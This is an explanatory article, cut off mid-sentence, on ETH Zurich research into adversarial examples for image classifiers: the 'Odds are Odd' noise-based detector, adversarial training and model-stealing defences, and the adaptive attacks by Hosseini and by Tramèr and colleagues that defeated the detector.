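# Yannic Kilcher's adversarial robustness research with Kevin Roth and Thomas Hofmann at ETH Zurich

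## What problem did Kilcher, Roth and Hofmann work on?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine learning model misclassify it. Yannic Kilcher, Kevin Roth and Thomas Hofmann wrote two papers on this problem at ETH Zurich. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed a statistical test for detecting such inputs. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, proved that a common way of hardening a network against them amounts, under stated conditions, to penalising a measure of the network's sensitivity.

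Both papers' title pages mark Roth and Kilcher as equal contributors, and Kilcher's GitHub account hosts the code for both. Hofmann led the group, and ETH's library record of *The odds are odd* (2019) lists the paper under Hofmann's unit. Roth had come to computer science from physics, according to DeepJudge, the legal-search company that Roth and Kilcher later founded with Paulina Grnarova. Kilcher took a doctorate in ETH's data analytics lab and later became widely known for YouTube videos about machine learning research, according to the introduction to The Gradient's *Yannic Kilcher on Being an AI Researcher and Educator*. As a doctoral student, Kilcher was interested in robustness, language processing, reinforcement learning and generative models.

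### What the attacker changes

A picture of a ship from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A neural network turns these numbers into ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The difference between the logits of two classes is their log-odds. To have the ship classified as a truck, an attacker must make the truck's logit the highest of the ten.

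The attacker has to do this within an attack budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the experiment allows. The size of a change is measured with a norm. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. For CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues set an L∞ budget of 8/255, so each value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can then end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and all 3,072 values can change that much at once. The L2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker with an L2 budget can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

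Networks tolerate random noise fairly well but are much more vulnerable to changes chosen by an attacker. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, a WideResNet (a large image-classification network) correctly classified 96.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.6% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, a budget of 2/255 was enough to reduce the accuracy of a network called ResNet-101 from 77.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy fell this far partly because the researchers deliberately picked the smallest budget at which almost every attack succeeded, but the budgets they picked are still small.

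To find the right change, the attacker needs to know how the outputs respond to the inputs. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists how much each output of a network changes when each input changes slightly; for the ship it has ten rows of 3,072 entries. Someone who has the model's architecture and weights can compute with it freely, using the same backward pass through the network that training uses. An attack with this knowledge is a white-box attack. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it runs as follows:

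1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the network's score for the correct class falls behind the others, and the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
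5. Repeat from the second step. Roth and colleagues mostly used 20 rounds.

One round is x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and Π is the projection. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing because this attacker increases the loss, so the 2020 paper uses the term "projected gradient ascent". An attacker who wants a particular wrong class computes the loss for that class and reduces it.

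### Why the authors treated it as a safety problem

Both papers open with the concern that deep networks are spreading into the real world, "including in safety-critical deployments", while this weakness remains. In the 2020 paper's Broader Impact statement, Roth and colleagues call adversarial examples a real danger because an attacker could use them to maliciously alter a system's behaviour. They expect people who train models to benefit, since a better account of how attacks work lets them make better-informed choices. Users of deployed systems could lose out, because a malevolent reader might also learn something from the theory. Roth and colleagues respond that the attack algorithms they analyse already exist, and that they believe the knowledge helps defenders more than it could help anyone design stronger attacks. The first point is plainly true of PGD, but the second is a judgement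 for which they offer no evidence.

Safety here means protecting a model from inputs that someone has maliciously altered. The authors make no claims in either paper about a model's goals or whether it might pursue the wrong ones. They ran their experiments on standard image collections and didn't test a safety-critical system, so any conclusion about, say, a vehicle's camera rests on analogy.

### Attacks from outside, and an early defence

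A company that sells access to a classifier normally keeps the weights private. Customers send inputs and receive answers, so an attacker among them cannot compute the gradient and must use a black-box attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner write in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that this is the case in many practical settings, and that adversarial examples have proved extremely difficult to defend against even there.

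One reason is that the attacker can build a substitute. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed how in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The attacker sends queries to the target, trains a new network to copy its answers, runs a white-box attack on the copy, and sends the resulting images to the target. This works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network will often fool another that has learned the same task.

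Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The best defense is a good offense*, tried to stop the copying. Commercial classifiers often return a probability for each of the leading classes along with the top label, and a thief can train on those probabilities. Kilcher and Hofmann proposed to make them slightly wrong. If y is the honest list of probabilities for an input x, the defender returns

y* = y + ε · sign(∇_y ‖∇_θ c(F_θ, x, y)‖₂)

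The inner gradient is the adjustment that training on this answer would make to a network's weights θ, where c is the training loss. The double bars measure the size of that adjustment, and the outer gradient gives the direction in which to change the probabilities to make it larger. Larger adjustments make the thief's training jump around instead of settling. Here ε limits the change to the answer, not to an image. The defender does not know what network the thief is training, so Kilcher and Hofmann computed the formula on the defender's own model F, reasoning that the thief is trying to reproduce it.

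They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ten substitute architectures. The attacker began with 150 labelled images and doubled the set six times, to 9,600, by constructing new queries. Most of the substitutes could exceed 60% accuracy from the first 150 images alone, but against the defence they ended up little better than random guessing, and the adversarial images made with them had little or no effect on the target. An ε as low as 0.003 was enough. Honest users would hardly have noticed the defence, since the top label stayed the same in about 99.9% of answers or more. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 and on photographed house numbers.

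Kilcher and Hofmann concede in a footnote that a thief can get around the defence by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the top label, as Papernot and colleagues had done. They answer that copying from labels alone is much less efficient, so it may take far more resources. That is plausible, but they report no experiment that measures how much more. Their results therefore apply to a thief who trusts the probabilities, and it remains unclear how well the method works against one who knows about the trick.

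### Two strategies of defence, as they stood in early 2019

Against a white-box attacker there is nothing to hide behind, and researchers had concentrated on two strategies: adversarial training and detection.

Adversarial training was the more popular. At each step of training, the defender attacks the network as it currently stands, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images as well as on the clean ones. Formally, the defender looks for the weights that minimise the average of

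ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ · max ℓ_adv(y, f(x*))

where the first term is the ordinary loss on a clean image x with label y, the maximum runs over all altered images x* within the budget, and λ sets how much the attacked images count. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. The weights change at every step, which means that the defender must generate the attacks afresh each time, and the cost of training rises roughly in proportion to the number of attack rounds.

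The method helped, at a price. Roth and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Ordinary training, clean / attacked | Adversarial training, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.2% / 2.6% | 87.3% / 55.2% |
| 7-layer network | 93.8% / 3.9% | 82.2% / 44.4% |
| 4-layer network | 73.5% / 14.5% | 68.2% / 40.4% |

The WideResNet lost about nine points of accuracy on clean images and still misclassified nearly half of the attacked ones. The size of the changes used in training also mattered. Papernot and colleagues used an approximate version of adversarial training in an experiment on a Google prediction service. When the training changes had size 0.15, images made with a substitute model still fooled the trained one up to 71.25% of the time; at 0.3 the attack no longer worked. They attributed the failure at 0.15 to gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient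 useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Roth and colleagues thought that adversarial training improved robustness to specific attacks but left models open to more cleverly designed ones.

It was not clear whether a good solution existed. In the 2020 paper, Roth and colleagues still listed four possibilities: that no robust model exists, that learning one takes too much data, that learning one takes too much computation, or that researchers had not yet found the right model or training method.

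Detection avoids some of these problems. The defender leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check that flags suspicious inputs, which is useful if a system can refuse an input or pass it to a person. Researchers had tested many possible signs of tampering. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues used statistical tests to find inputs that do not follow the distribution of natural data. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues trained a second network to tell natural from adversarial inputs using the classifier's internal activity. Reuben Feinman and colleagues looked for inputs on which the classifier was unusually uncertain, in one version by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) and measuring how much the predictions varied. Weilin Xu and colleagues compared the classifier's predictions for an image and a simplified copy, a method known as feature squeezing.

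Detection methods had a poor record. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks to get past ten of them. According to Roth and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner considered only the dropout method to be not completely broken, but their attack still evaded it 98% of the time on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing came later and was not among the ten. Xu and colleagues used only MNIST to test it against attackers who knew about it, and found that it was not immune.

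Carlini and Wagner's result depended on adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Defenders can easily forget to try them. An ordinary PGD attacker may know a model's weights without knowing that the model has a detector, and does not try to evade one. If the detector gives each image a suspicion score, an adaptive attacker can run PGD on a combined loss, so that each step pushes the image towards the wrong class and also keeps the score low. If the detector relies on random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise to find a change that works for most of them. Carlini and Wagner used a method of this second kind against dropout.

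Such tests matter because a claim that a model is robust at a given budget covers every possible change within that budget, while a failed attack shows only that one search method found nothing. A high detection rate against standard PGD is therefore weak evidence if PGD was not designed to find images that the detector would miss. Attackers can also read published defences, so an informed attacker is realistic as well as hard to defend against. Roth and colleagues knew the 2017 results, and their paper includes an attack by what they call a "defense-aware" adversary, who averages each PGD step over 100 noisy copies of the image.

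## How does the "Odds are Odd" test detect a manipulated image?

The test adds random noise to an image and measures how the network's log-odds change. They change slightly and in no particular direction if the image is clean, but tend to move back towards the class the network would have predicted before the attack if it is adversarial. Roth and colleagues therefore flag an image when its log-odds move further than they normally would for a clean one.

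Adding random noise was already a well-known way to try to undo an attack and restore the right label, but plain noise usually lowers accuracy too much for the number of labels it restores. When Roth and colleagues added small to moderate noise to attacked images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of the leading alternative, but it never became the highest. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from theory: random noise is very unlikely to turn an attacked image into one that the network classifies correctly. Roth and colleagues therefore use noise to detect attacks. Their test measures how the noise changes the network's class scores, which still shift even though the label may stay wrong.

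### The procedure

Suppose the network predicts class y for an image x, and let z be any other class. The log-odds between them are

f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the logit of class y. This is negative for every z, because y has the highest logit. The defender adds a random noise pattern η to the image and records the shift:

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x)

A raw shift means little by itself. Networks confuse some pairs of classes more easily than others, and even on clean images the log-odds tend to rise slightly under noise as the network becomes less certain. The defender therefore works out in advance, from clean training images of class y, the mean shift μ_{y,z} and its standard deviation σ_{y,z}. The score for a new image is the average, over many noise patterns, of the standardised shift:

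ḡ_{y,z}(x) = average over η of [g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z}] / σ_{y,z}

Each pair of classes has its own threshold τ_{y,z}. The test flags the image if at least one class z reaches its threshold, that is, if

max over z ≠ y of {ḡ_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z}} ≥ 0

Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli (two-valued) noise at several magnitudes and drew 256 samples for each combination of noise source and magnitude. They ran the test separately for each noise source and took a majority vote.

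The same scores suggest a corrected label. The simplest rule picks the class that exceeds its threshold by the most:

G(x) = the class z with the largest ḡ_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z}

The predicted class y counts as zero in this comparison, so an image keeps its label if no other class reaches its threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, a network classifies an image as "cat", with dog-versus-cat log-odds of −4.0. Over the noisy copies the log-odds average −1.5, a shift of 2.5. Clean cat images shift by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the score is (2.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 4.4. If the threshold for this pair is 2.5, the test flags the image. If the truck-versus-cat log-odds shift by 0.6, where clean cats average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, truck's score is 1.0. If no other class scores higher than dog, the corrected label is "dog". Because −1.5 is still negative,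 the network still scores "cat" above "dog" on average on the noisy copies, so a defender who only added noise and read off the label would probably have got the wrong answer.

Roth and colleagues also tried a more elaborate correction. For each predicted class, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify the true class from the full set of scores. This helped most when several classes exceeded their thresholds by large, similar amounts. The corrected accuracies they report come from this version.

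### Why noise moves the log-odds back

Their explanation starts at the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, φ(x), and the last layer computes each logit as an inner product, f_y(x) = ⟨w_y, φ(x)⟩, where w_y is a list of weights for class y. If y* is the true class and y is the class the attacker wants, the log-odds between them are ⟨w_y − w_y*, φ(x)⟩. Only movement along the direction w_y − w_y* changes this number, so an attacker who could set the features directly would push them straight in that direction.

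Real attackers can change only the pixels, so they need a pixel change that moves the features in this way. Gradient attacks come close to finding one. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

∇_x ℓ = J_φ(x)ᵀ ∇_φ ℓ

where J_φ is the Jacobian of the features. For the usual training loss, and while the true class is far ahead, ∇_φ ℓ is approximately w_y* − w_y. A step that reduces the loss for class y is therefore the ideal feature movement, w_y − w_y*, translated into pixels by the transposed Jacobian. Roboticists use the same method to work out how an arm's joints should turn to bring its hand to a given point.

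Measurements were consistent with this explanation. Attacks moved the features significantly further than random noise of about the same size did, and moved them much further along the difference between the two classes' weights.

That explains where the attack pushes the features, but not why noise should push them back. For this Roth and colleagues rely on a conjecture, that common attacks find changes which overfit to the particular image. Adding noise to an attacked image gives the same result as applying the attacker's change to a noisy copy of the original, since x* + Δx + η = x* + η + Δx. The attacker chose Δx to work on x*, and if the conjecture is right it works less well on the noisy copy. The features then slip back along the line on which the attack had pushed them. The test measures movement along exactly this line, because the shift can also be written as

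g_{y,z}(x, η) = ⟨w_z − w_y, φ(x + η) − φ(x)⟩

and when z is the true class, w_z − w_y points the opposite way from the attack.

According to its abstract, the paper gives conditions under which detection is guaranteed to be effective. Its propositions identify the best direction for an attack in feature space and show that small gradient-like steps approach it, but they do not prove that noise must reverse an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) identifies the defence's main assumption, which is that adversarial examples are less robust to noise than benign ones. Only experiments can show which attacks this is true of.

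### The adversarial cone

Roth and colleagues examined what surrounds an adversarial image by taking flat slices through the space of possible images. Each slice contained the line from a natural image to its adversarial version and a random direction perpendicular to that line. When they averaged the network's probability for the true class over many slices, the adversarial image lay inside a cone-like region with the true class on either side. They called this region the adversarial cone. A random step from inside the cone tends to raise the true class's probability. They describe the image as "surrounded", but this holds only statistically, since adding noise did not generally make the true class the most probable one.

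Closeness to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's prediction changes, can't explain why the test can detect adversarial images. If an attack stopped as soon as it crossed the boundary, almost any nudge would send the image back, so the researchers measured distances to the nearest boundary with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest way across. The average distance was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones, so the adversarial images were slightly further from a boundary. Along the line from the natural image to the adversarial one, the prediction changed 43% of the way on average.

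They also had reason to expect movement towards the original class in particular, because with the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an adversarial image was only about 0.075 times as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset.

Later work supports part of this account. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured how much Gaussian noise can be added to an image before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies keep the same label. For VGG16, an ImageNet network, this amount was about 13 times as large for natural goldfinch images as for adversarial versions of them. For the older AlexNet, the ratio was about three. But the noisy copies did not always return to the original class. In one example, a goldfinch image altered to be classified as an indigo bunting was classified as a goldfinch again only over a short range of noise levels, after which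 other classes took over. In some examples, the original class never dominated. These results are weaker evidence for the correction step than for detection, but they do not contradict the test, which needs only a shift in the scores.

The instability also depends on the network. In very small networks trained on handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues found that adversarial images were instead more stable than natural ones, because the attack had to change the image so much to succeed. The cone they observed in larger networks is therefore not a general property of adversarial examples.

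### Results against standard attacks

Roth and colleagues ran the test on three CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks, using PGD attacks that ignored the detector.

| Dataset | Network | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged | Accuracy after correction, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.0% / 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.6% / 89.5% |
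| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 71.0% / 67.6% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% | not reported |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% | not reported |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% | not reported |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% | not reported |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% | not reported |

The correction raised the WideResNet's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7% while lowering its accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, detection worked better on larger networks, which fits Bell and colleagues' later findings about small ones. Roth and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate below 1%, but two of the eight networks missed that target.

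Detection stayed nearly constant as the attack's length increased from 10 to 1,000 rounds of PGD. Weaker attacks, with a smaller budget or with part of the change randomly deleted, were harder to detect but also fooled the network less often. These two effects roughly cancelled out in the corrected accuracy.

Changing the type of attack mattered more. On the 7-layer network, Roth and colleagues tried PGD with an L2 budget and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class. For these experiments, they set the thresholds to allow up to 5% false positives. The test flagged 96.1% of the L2 PGD images and 1.0% of clean ones, and corrected accuracy on the attacked images was 92.9%. Against Carlini-Wagner, it flagged 91.6% of attacked images and 4.8% of clean ones, and corrected accuracy fell to 77.9%. Roth and colleagues describe the overall loss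 as slight, which is fair for L2 PGD but less so for Carlini-Wagner, where more than a fifth of the attacked images were still misclassified after correction.

How far such results are likely to carry over to new attacks depends partly on the images used for calibration. The means and standard deviations come from clean images only, but the logistic correction needs adversarial images, and Roth and colleagues trained it on PGD examples. They call the detection test itself "completely attack agnostic". The formula does not depend on the attack, but according to their appendix, they chose the thresholds on held-out images that included adversarial ones. The permitted false positive rate would be enough to set a single threshold, but CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, and attacked images can help decide how to divide the permitted false alarms among them. Tuning may not require attacked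 images. According to *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), the released code standardises the score and compares it with the 99.9th percentile of a normal distribution, a cut-off that requires no attacked images.

### Comparison with other defences

Against PGD, the test did much better than the published results for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 55% of attacked images with a false positive rate below 5%, and its corrected accuracy on them was 56%. On ImageNet it detected 64%, against 99% for the new test. Feature squeezing did better against Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, where it detected 100% and reached 83% accuracy after correction. Roth and colleagues suggest that calibrating on L2 attacks would improve their own figures, which is reasonable but untested. The two sets of results come from different networks,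 so small differences between them mean little, but the gap on PGD is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

The detector with correction also scored higher than the adversarially trained WideResNet, with 92.7% against 55.2% under PGD and 96.0% against 87.3% on clean images. However, the PGD test was easier for the detector. With adversarial training the network is the whole defence, so PGD attacks all of it, whereas ordinary PGD doesn't try to evade a detector. The 37-point difference under PGD therefore shows how well the detector handles an attacker who doesn't know about it, but is weak evidence of which defence is stronger.

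The test had more mixed results in other researchers' experiments with standard attacks, doing well in some cases and failing in others. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* compares several detectors on CIFAR-10, street-view house numbers and handwritten digits, using Roth and colleagues' own code for their test. The main comparison used a PGD budget of only 1/255 to make detection difficult, so some decline was to be expected. The test outperformed the other detectors on CIFAR-10 against Carlini-Wagner attacks of varying strength. The suggested reason is that these attacks skew the log-odds between a pair of classes, and the test examines those log-odds.

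Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tried nine defences against an attacker who trains a substitute network on the original training data and never queries the defence. On CIFAR-10, the noise test was one of two defences that improved accuracy on attacked images by at least 25 percentage points. It fell short of that on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reports that adapting the test to use a trained classifier improved detection further, so the log-odds apparently contain more information than the original thresholds use.

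### False alarms and computing cost

Most systems receive far more clean inputs than adversarial ones, so even a false positive rate of 0.2% can make most alarms false. Suppose that 100 of a million images are adversarial. At the WideResNet's rates, the test would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag 0.2% of the 999,900 clean images, or about 2,000, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. At the rates for Carlini-Wagner attacks on the 7-layer network, it would catch about 92 adversarial images and raise about 48,000 false alarms, more than 500 for each real one.

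Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged image. Checking 2,100 images out of a million by hand may be manageable, but refusing every flagged input would turn away about 20 honest users for each attacker stopped. Automatic correction does less harm, at least for the WideResNet, whose accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

The test also takes more computing time, because the network has to process every noisy copy, and the time per image grows in proportion to the number of copies. Three kinds of noise at, say, four magnitudes each, with 256 copies per combination, would mean 3 × 4 × 256 = 3,072 passes through the network for one image, instead of the one an undefended classifier needs. Roth and colleagues report that using only the best combination of noise type and magnitude, with fewer copies, made classification about ten times faster without a large drop in performance.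 The defender must also run noisy copies of the training images through the network to obtain the means and standard deviations, but only once for each model.

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* reports that on CIFAR-10 the noise test took about 143 minutes for each of the five parts of the test data, while the paper's own detector took under three. The gap was much smaller on house numbers, at about 34 minutes against six, where the classifier was a smaller network and each noisy copy took less time to process.

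## Did the detection test survive attackers who knew about it?

No. Within a year of the paper's publication, two groups of researchers had designed attacks against the test, and it flagged almost none of the resulting images. In their introduction, Roth and colleagues had claimed that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". Their own experiment with such an adversary already contradicted this:

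| Network | Attacked images flagged, standard PGD | Attacked images flagged, defence-aware attack | Clean images flagged in the defence-aware test | Accuracy after correction in that test, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 99.1% | 71.4% | 4.5% | 91.7% / 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% | 75.5% | 2.8% | 91.2% / 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% | 81.3% | 4.1% | 69.0% / 56.5% |

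On the WideResNet, 28.6% of the attacked images got past the test. An attacker often needs only one success, and if each image independently had that chance of escaping, at least one in five attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. The drop from 99.1% detection also understates the loss, because Roth and colleagues allowed up to 5% false positives in this experiment but aimed for less than 1% in the standard one. Larger networks had done better against standard PGD, but the smallest network did best here.

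Roth and colleagues call the results "remarkably high compared to the undefended network", and the undefended WideResNet did classify only 2.8% of these images correctly. However, the corrected accuracy of 56.0% is about the same as the 55.2% that the adversarially trained WideResNet reached under ordinary PGD. The attacks differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the detector's 37-point lead over adversarial training disappears once the attacker accounts for the detector.

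Their attacker averaged over noisy copies of the image, as Carlini and Wagner had done against the dropout detector. Roth and colleagues also tried other variants, including one that computed gradients through the statistical test itself, and found that averaging worked best. The dropout detector had almost always failed against this method, so the new test's 71.4% looked like a large improvement. But the method may have been better suited to attacking dropout than to attacking the new test.

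In their appendix, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann give three reasons why the correction step should be hard to attack. It uses only a few scores (nine for CIFAR-10), the scores depend on random noise, and the classifier that uses them is very simple. These are reasonable obstacles to a standard attack on that classifier, but they don't ensure that a misclassified image will have unusual scores.

### Two attacks designed for the test

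Roth and colleagues presented the test at the ICML conference on 12 June 2019. In July, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran published *Are Odds Really Odd?*, in which they attacked the test on a ResNet-56 network using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the same budget of 8/255. With the thresholds set to allow 5% false positives, the test flagged at most 2.2% of their adversarial images, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of all images at random. If 100 of a million images were adversarial, as in the earlier example, the test would catch about two of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

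To fix the detector, Hosseini and colleagues retrained it on the new images, and it then caught 62.7% of them. When they adapted the attack to the retrained detector, that rate fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining, the detector still caught only 2.9%. It therefore didn't fail only because Roth and colleagues had chosen poor thresholds or calibrated it on too few kinds of attack.

Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry reached the same result in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They selected thirteen defences accepted at leading machine learning conferences and defeated all of them. For the noise test, they ran Roth and colleagues' code in the setting where the original paper had reported 71.4% detection. Against their first attack, the test flagged 17% of adversarial images with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources. Using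 ten sources worked less well even though it takes thousands of noisy copies per image, probably because each extra source adds another chance of a false alarm, and the test must become less sensitive to keep the false positive rate fixed. Against a stronger version of the attack, the test flagged 0%, and the network misclassified every image.

Tramèr and colleagues say that Hosseini and colleagues independently developed an attack very similar to theirs. Two teams working on different networks are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so the result is very reliable by the standards of experiments in this field.

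The share of researchers who tested their defences against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues wrote. They argue that the remaining weakness was in how people designed those tests. Researchers often reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without asking what the new defence required. This fairly describes what Roth and colleagues did. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in that evaluation, except perhaps that it reported little beyond the detection rates.

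A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* asked how many of the thirteen defences needed a specially designed attack, since better-tuned PGD seemed to be enough for many. The design clearly mattered for the noise test, since neither ordinary PGD nor the borrowed method came close to matching an attack made for it.

### Why the test failed

The average shift that the test measures is the difference between two leads of the predicted class y over another class z:

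[f_y(x) − f_z(x)] − average over η of [f_y(x + η) − f_z(x + η)]

The first bracket is y's lead over z on the original image, and the second is y's lead on a noisy copy. In the earlier example, cat's lead over dog fell from 4.0 to 1.5, a shift of 2.5. The shift can be large because the original lead was unusually big or because the noise removes most of an ordinary lead.

Standard attacks tend to give the wrong class either an abnormally large lead or an unstable one. PGD produces a large lead because it keeps increasing the network's confidence in the wrong class. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it stops close to the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to change the answer. But an image is misclassified as soon as a wrong class has the highest logit, even if its lead is neither abnormal nor unstable. The test measures sensitivity to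 noise, which is a by-product of how the common attacks search, so it can't detect an attack that doesn't produce that sensitivity.

This also explains the 71.4%. According to Tramèr and colleagues, averaging over noisy copies makes the wrong label more stable under noise but still allows the network to become overconfident in it, so Roth and colleagues' attacker had removed only one of the two signs. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the defence to a "common misconception" that the peculiarities of standard attacks will reveal every adversarial example. Roth and colleagues were more careful in the body of their paper, where they limited their conjecture to "common" attacks and "many existing" network architectures. But their introduction made a claim about any informed adversary, which the conjecture could not support even if it was true.

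The observation about standard attacks has held up well in experiments by Hosseini and colleagues and, for larger image networks, by Bell and colleagues. In 2020 it was still an open question how well the test would work with an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail in that case, and they left the question as an exercise.

### What a reliable detector would imply

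There is a more general reason to be suspicious of very high detection rates. At an ICML workshop, Tramèr (2021), in *Contributed Talk #4*, presented a paper called *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose that a detector really works at budget ε. It accepts clean images, and for any image within ε of a clean one, the system either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Someone with unlimited computing power could then turn it into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2:

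1. Take the image to be classified, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from a clean original.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so if the detector accepts that image, its label must be right. Nobody could run this search in practice, but the argument shows that anyone who claims a detector is robust within ε is also claiming that a classifier robust within ε/2 exists.

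The WideResNet classified 96.2% of clean images correctly, and the test flagged 0.2% of clean images and missed 0.9% of attacked ones. If those rates held for every possible change within 8/255, there would be a classifier with about 95% accuracy against any change up to 4/255. The adversarially trained WideResNet scored only 87.3% with no attack. This gap doesn't prove the detection claim false, but if the claim were true, the test would have been a far bigger advance than Roth and colleagues presented it as. More likely, standard PGD had not found the images that the test would miss.

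### Attackers without the weights

Hosseini, Tramèr and their colleagues assumed a white-box attacker. A defence that fails against one might still be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Mahmood and colleagues tested an attacker who never queries the defence and another who trains the substitute network on the defence's answers. They call the second attacker adaptive because the substitute learns from the defence. Tramèr and colleagues use the term more strictly, for an attacker who designs the images to get past the detector, which Mahmood's attacker does not do.

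They measured the gain in accuracy on attacked images over an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the noise test gained 19.3 percentage points on average across attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, it gained only 2.32 points. Its largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 31.9 points, against an attacker with all the training data. Buffer Zones, a defence that combines the votes of several networks and flags disagreements, gained 66.7 points against the same attack but lost about 17 points of accuracy on clean images.

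Mahmood and colleagues suggest that detection helps by limiting the attacker's training data. The attacker's substitute model has no "adversarial" class, so the attacker cannot train it on images that the defence flags instead of labelling. They add that this works only while the test is accurate and does little harm to results on clean images. The difference between the two datasets shows how much these conditions matter, and a defender who used the test on a new kind of image could not assume that the CIFAR-10 gain would carry over.

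### How the authors responded

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences before submitting their paper and offered to share code or adversarial images. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked. The paper doesn't name the team that did not reply, so it is unclear whether Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann acknowledged that the attack on their test worked.

The introduction to Roth and colleagues' 2020 paper still lists detection as one of the two main defence strategies and does not discuss the attacks. Kilcher posted a YouTube video with the same title as the detection paper. In January 2021, Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast he co-hosted, had Tramèr, Carlini and Brendel as guests, and the episode notes list their paper on adaptive attacks. The chapter list for Metacast's *Adversarial Examples* (2021) begins with an introduction by "Yannic" and includes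 "Defenses are easily broken" and "Self deception in academia". Kilcher was evidently willing to give critics of such defences a platform, but doing so was not a reply about the test itself.

### Using noise to prove a guarantee

At the end of the detection paper, Roth and colleagues ask whether any criterion could certify that their method protects a given model. For a different use of noise, such a criterion already existed. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published it in 2019 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They also classify many noisy copies of an image, but they make the most common answer the prediction itself. Any network f can serve as the base, and the smoothed classifier is

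g(x) = the class that f returns most often for x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image with an L2 length below

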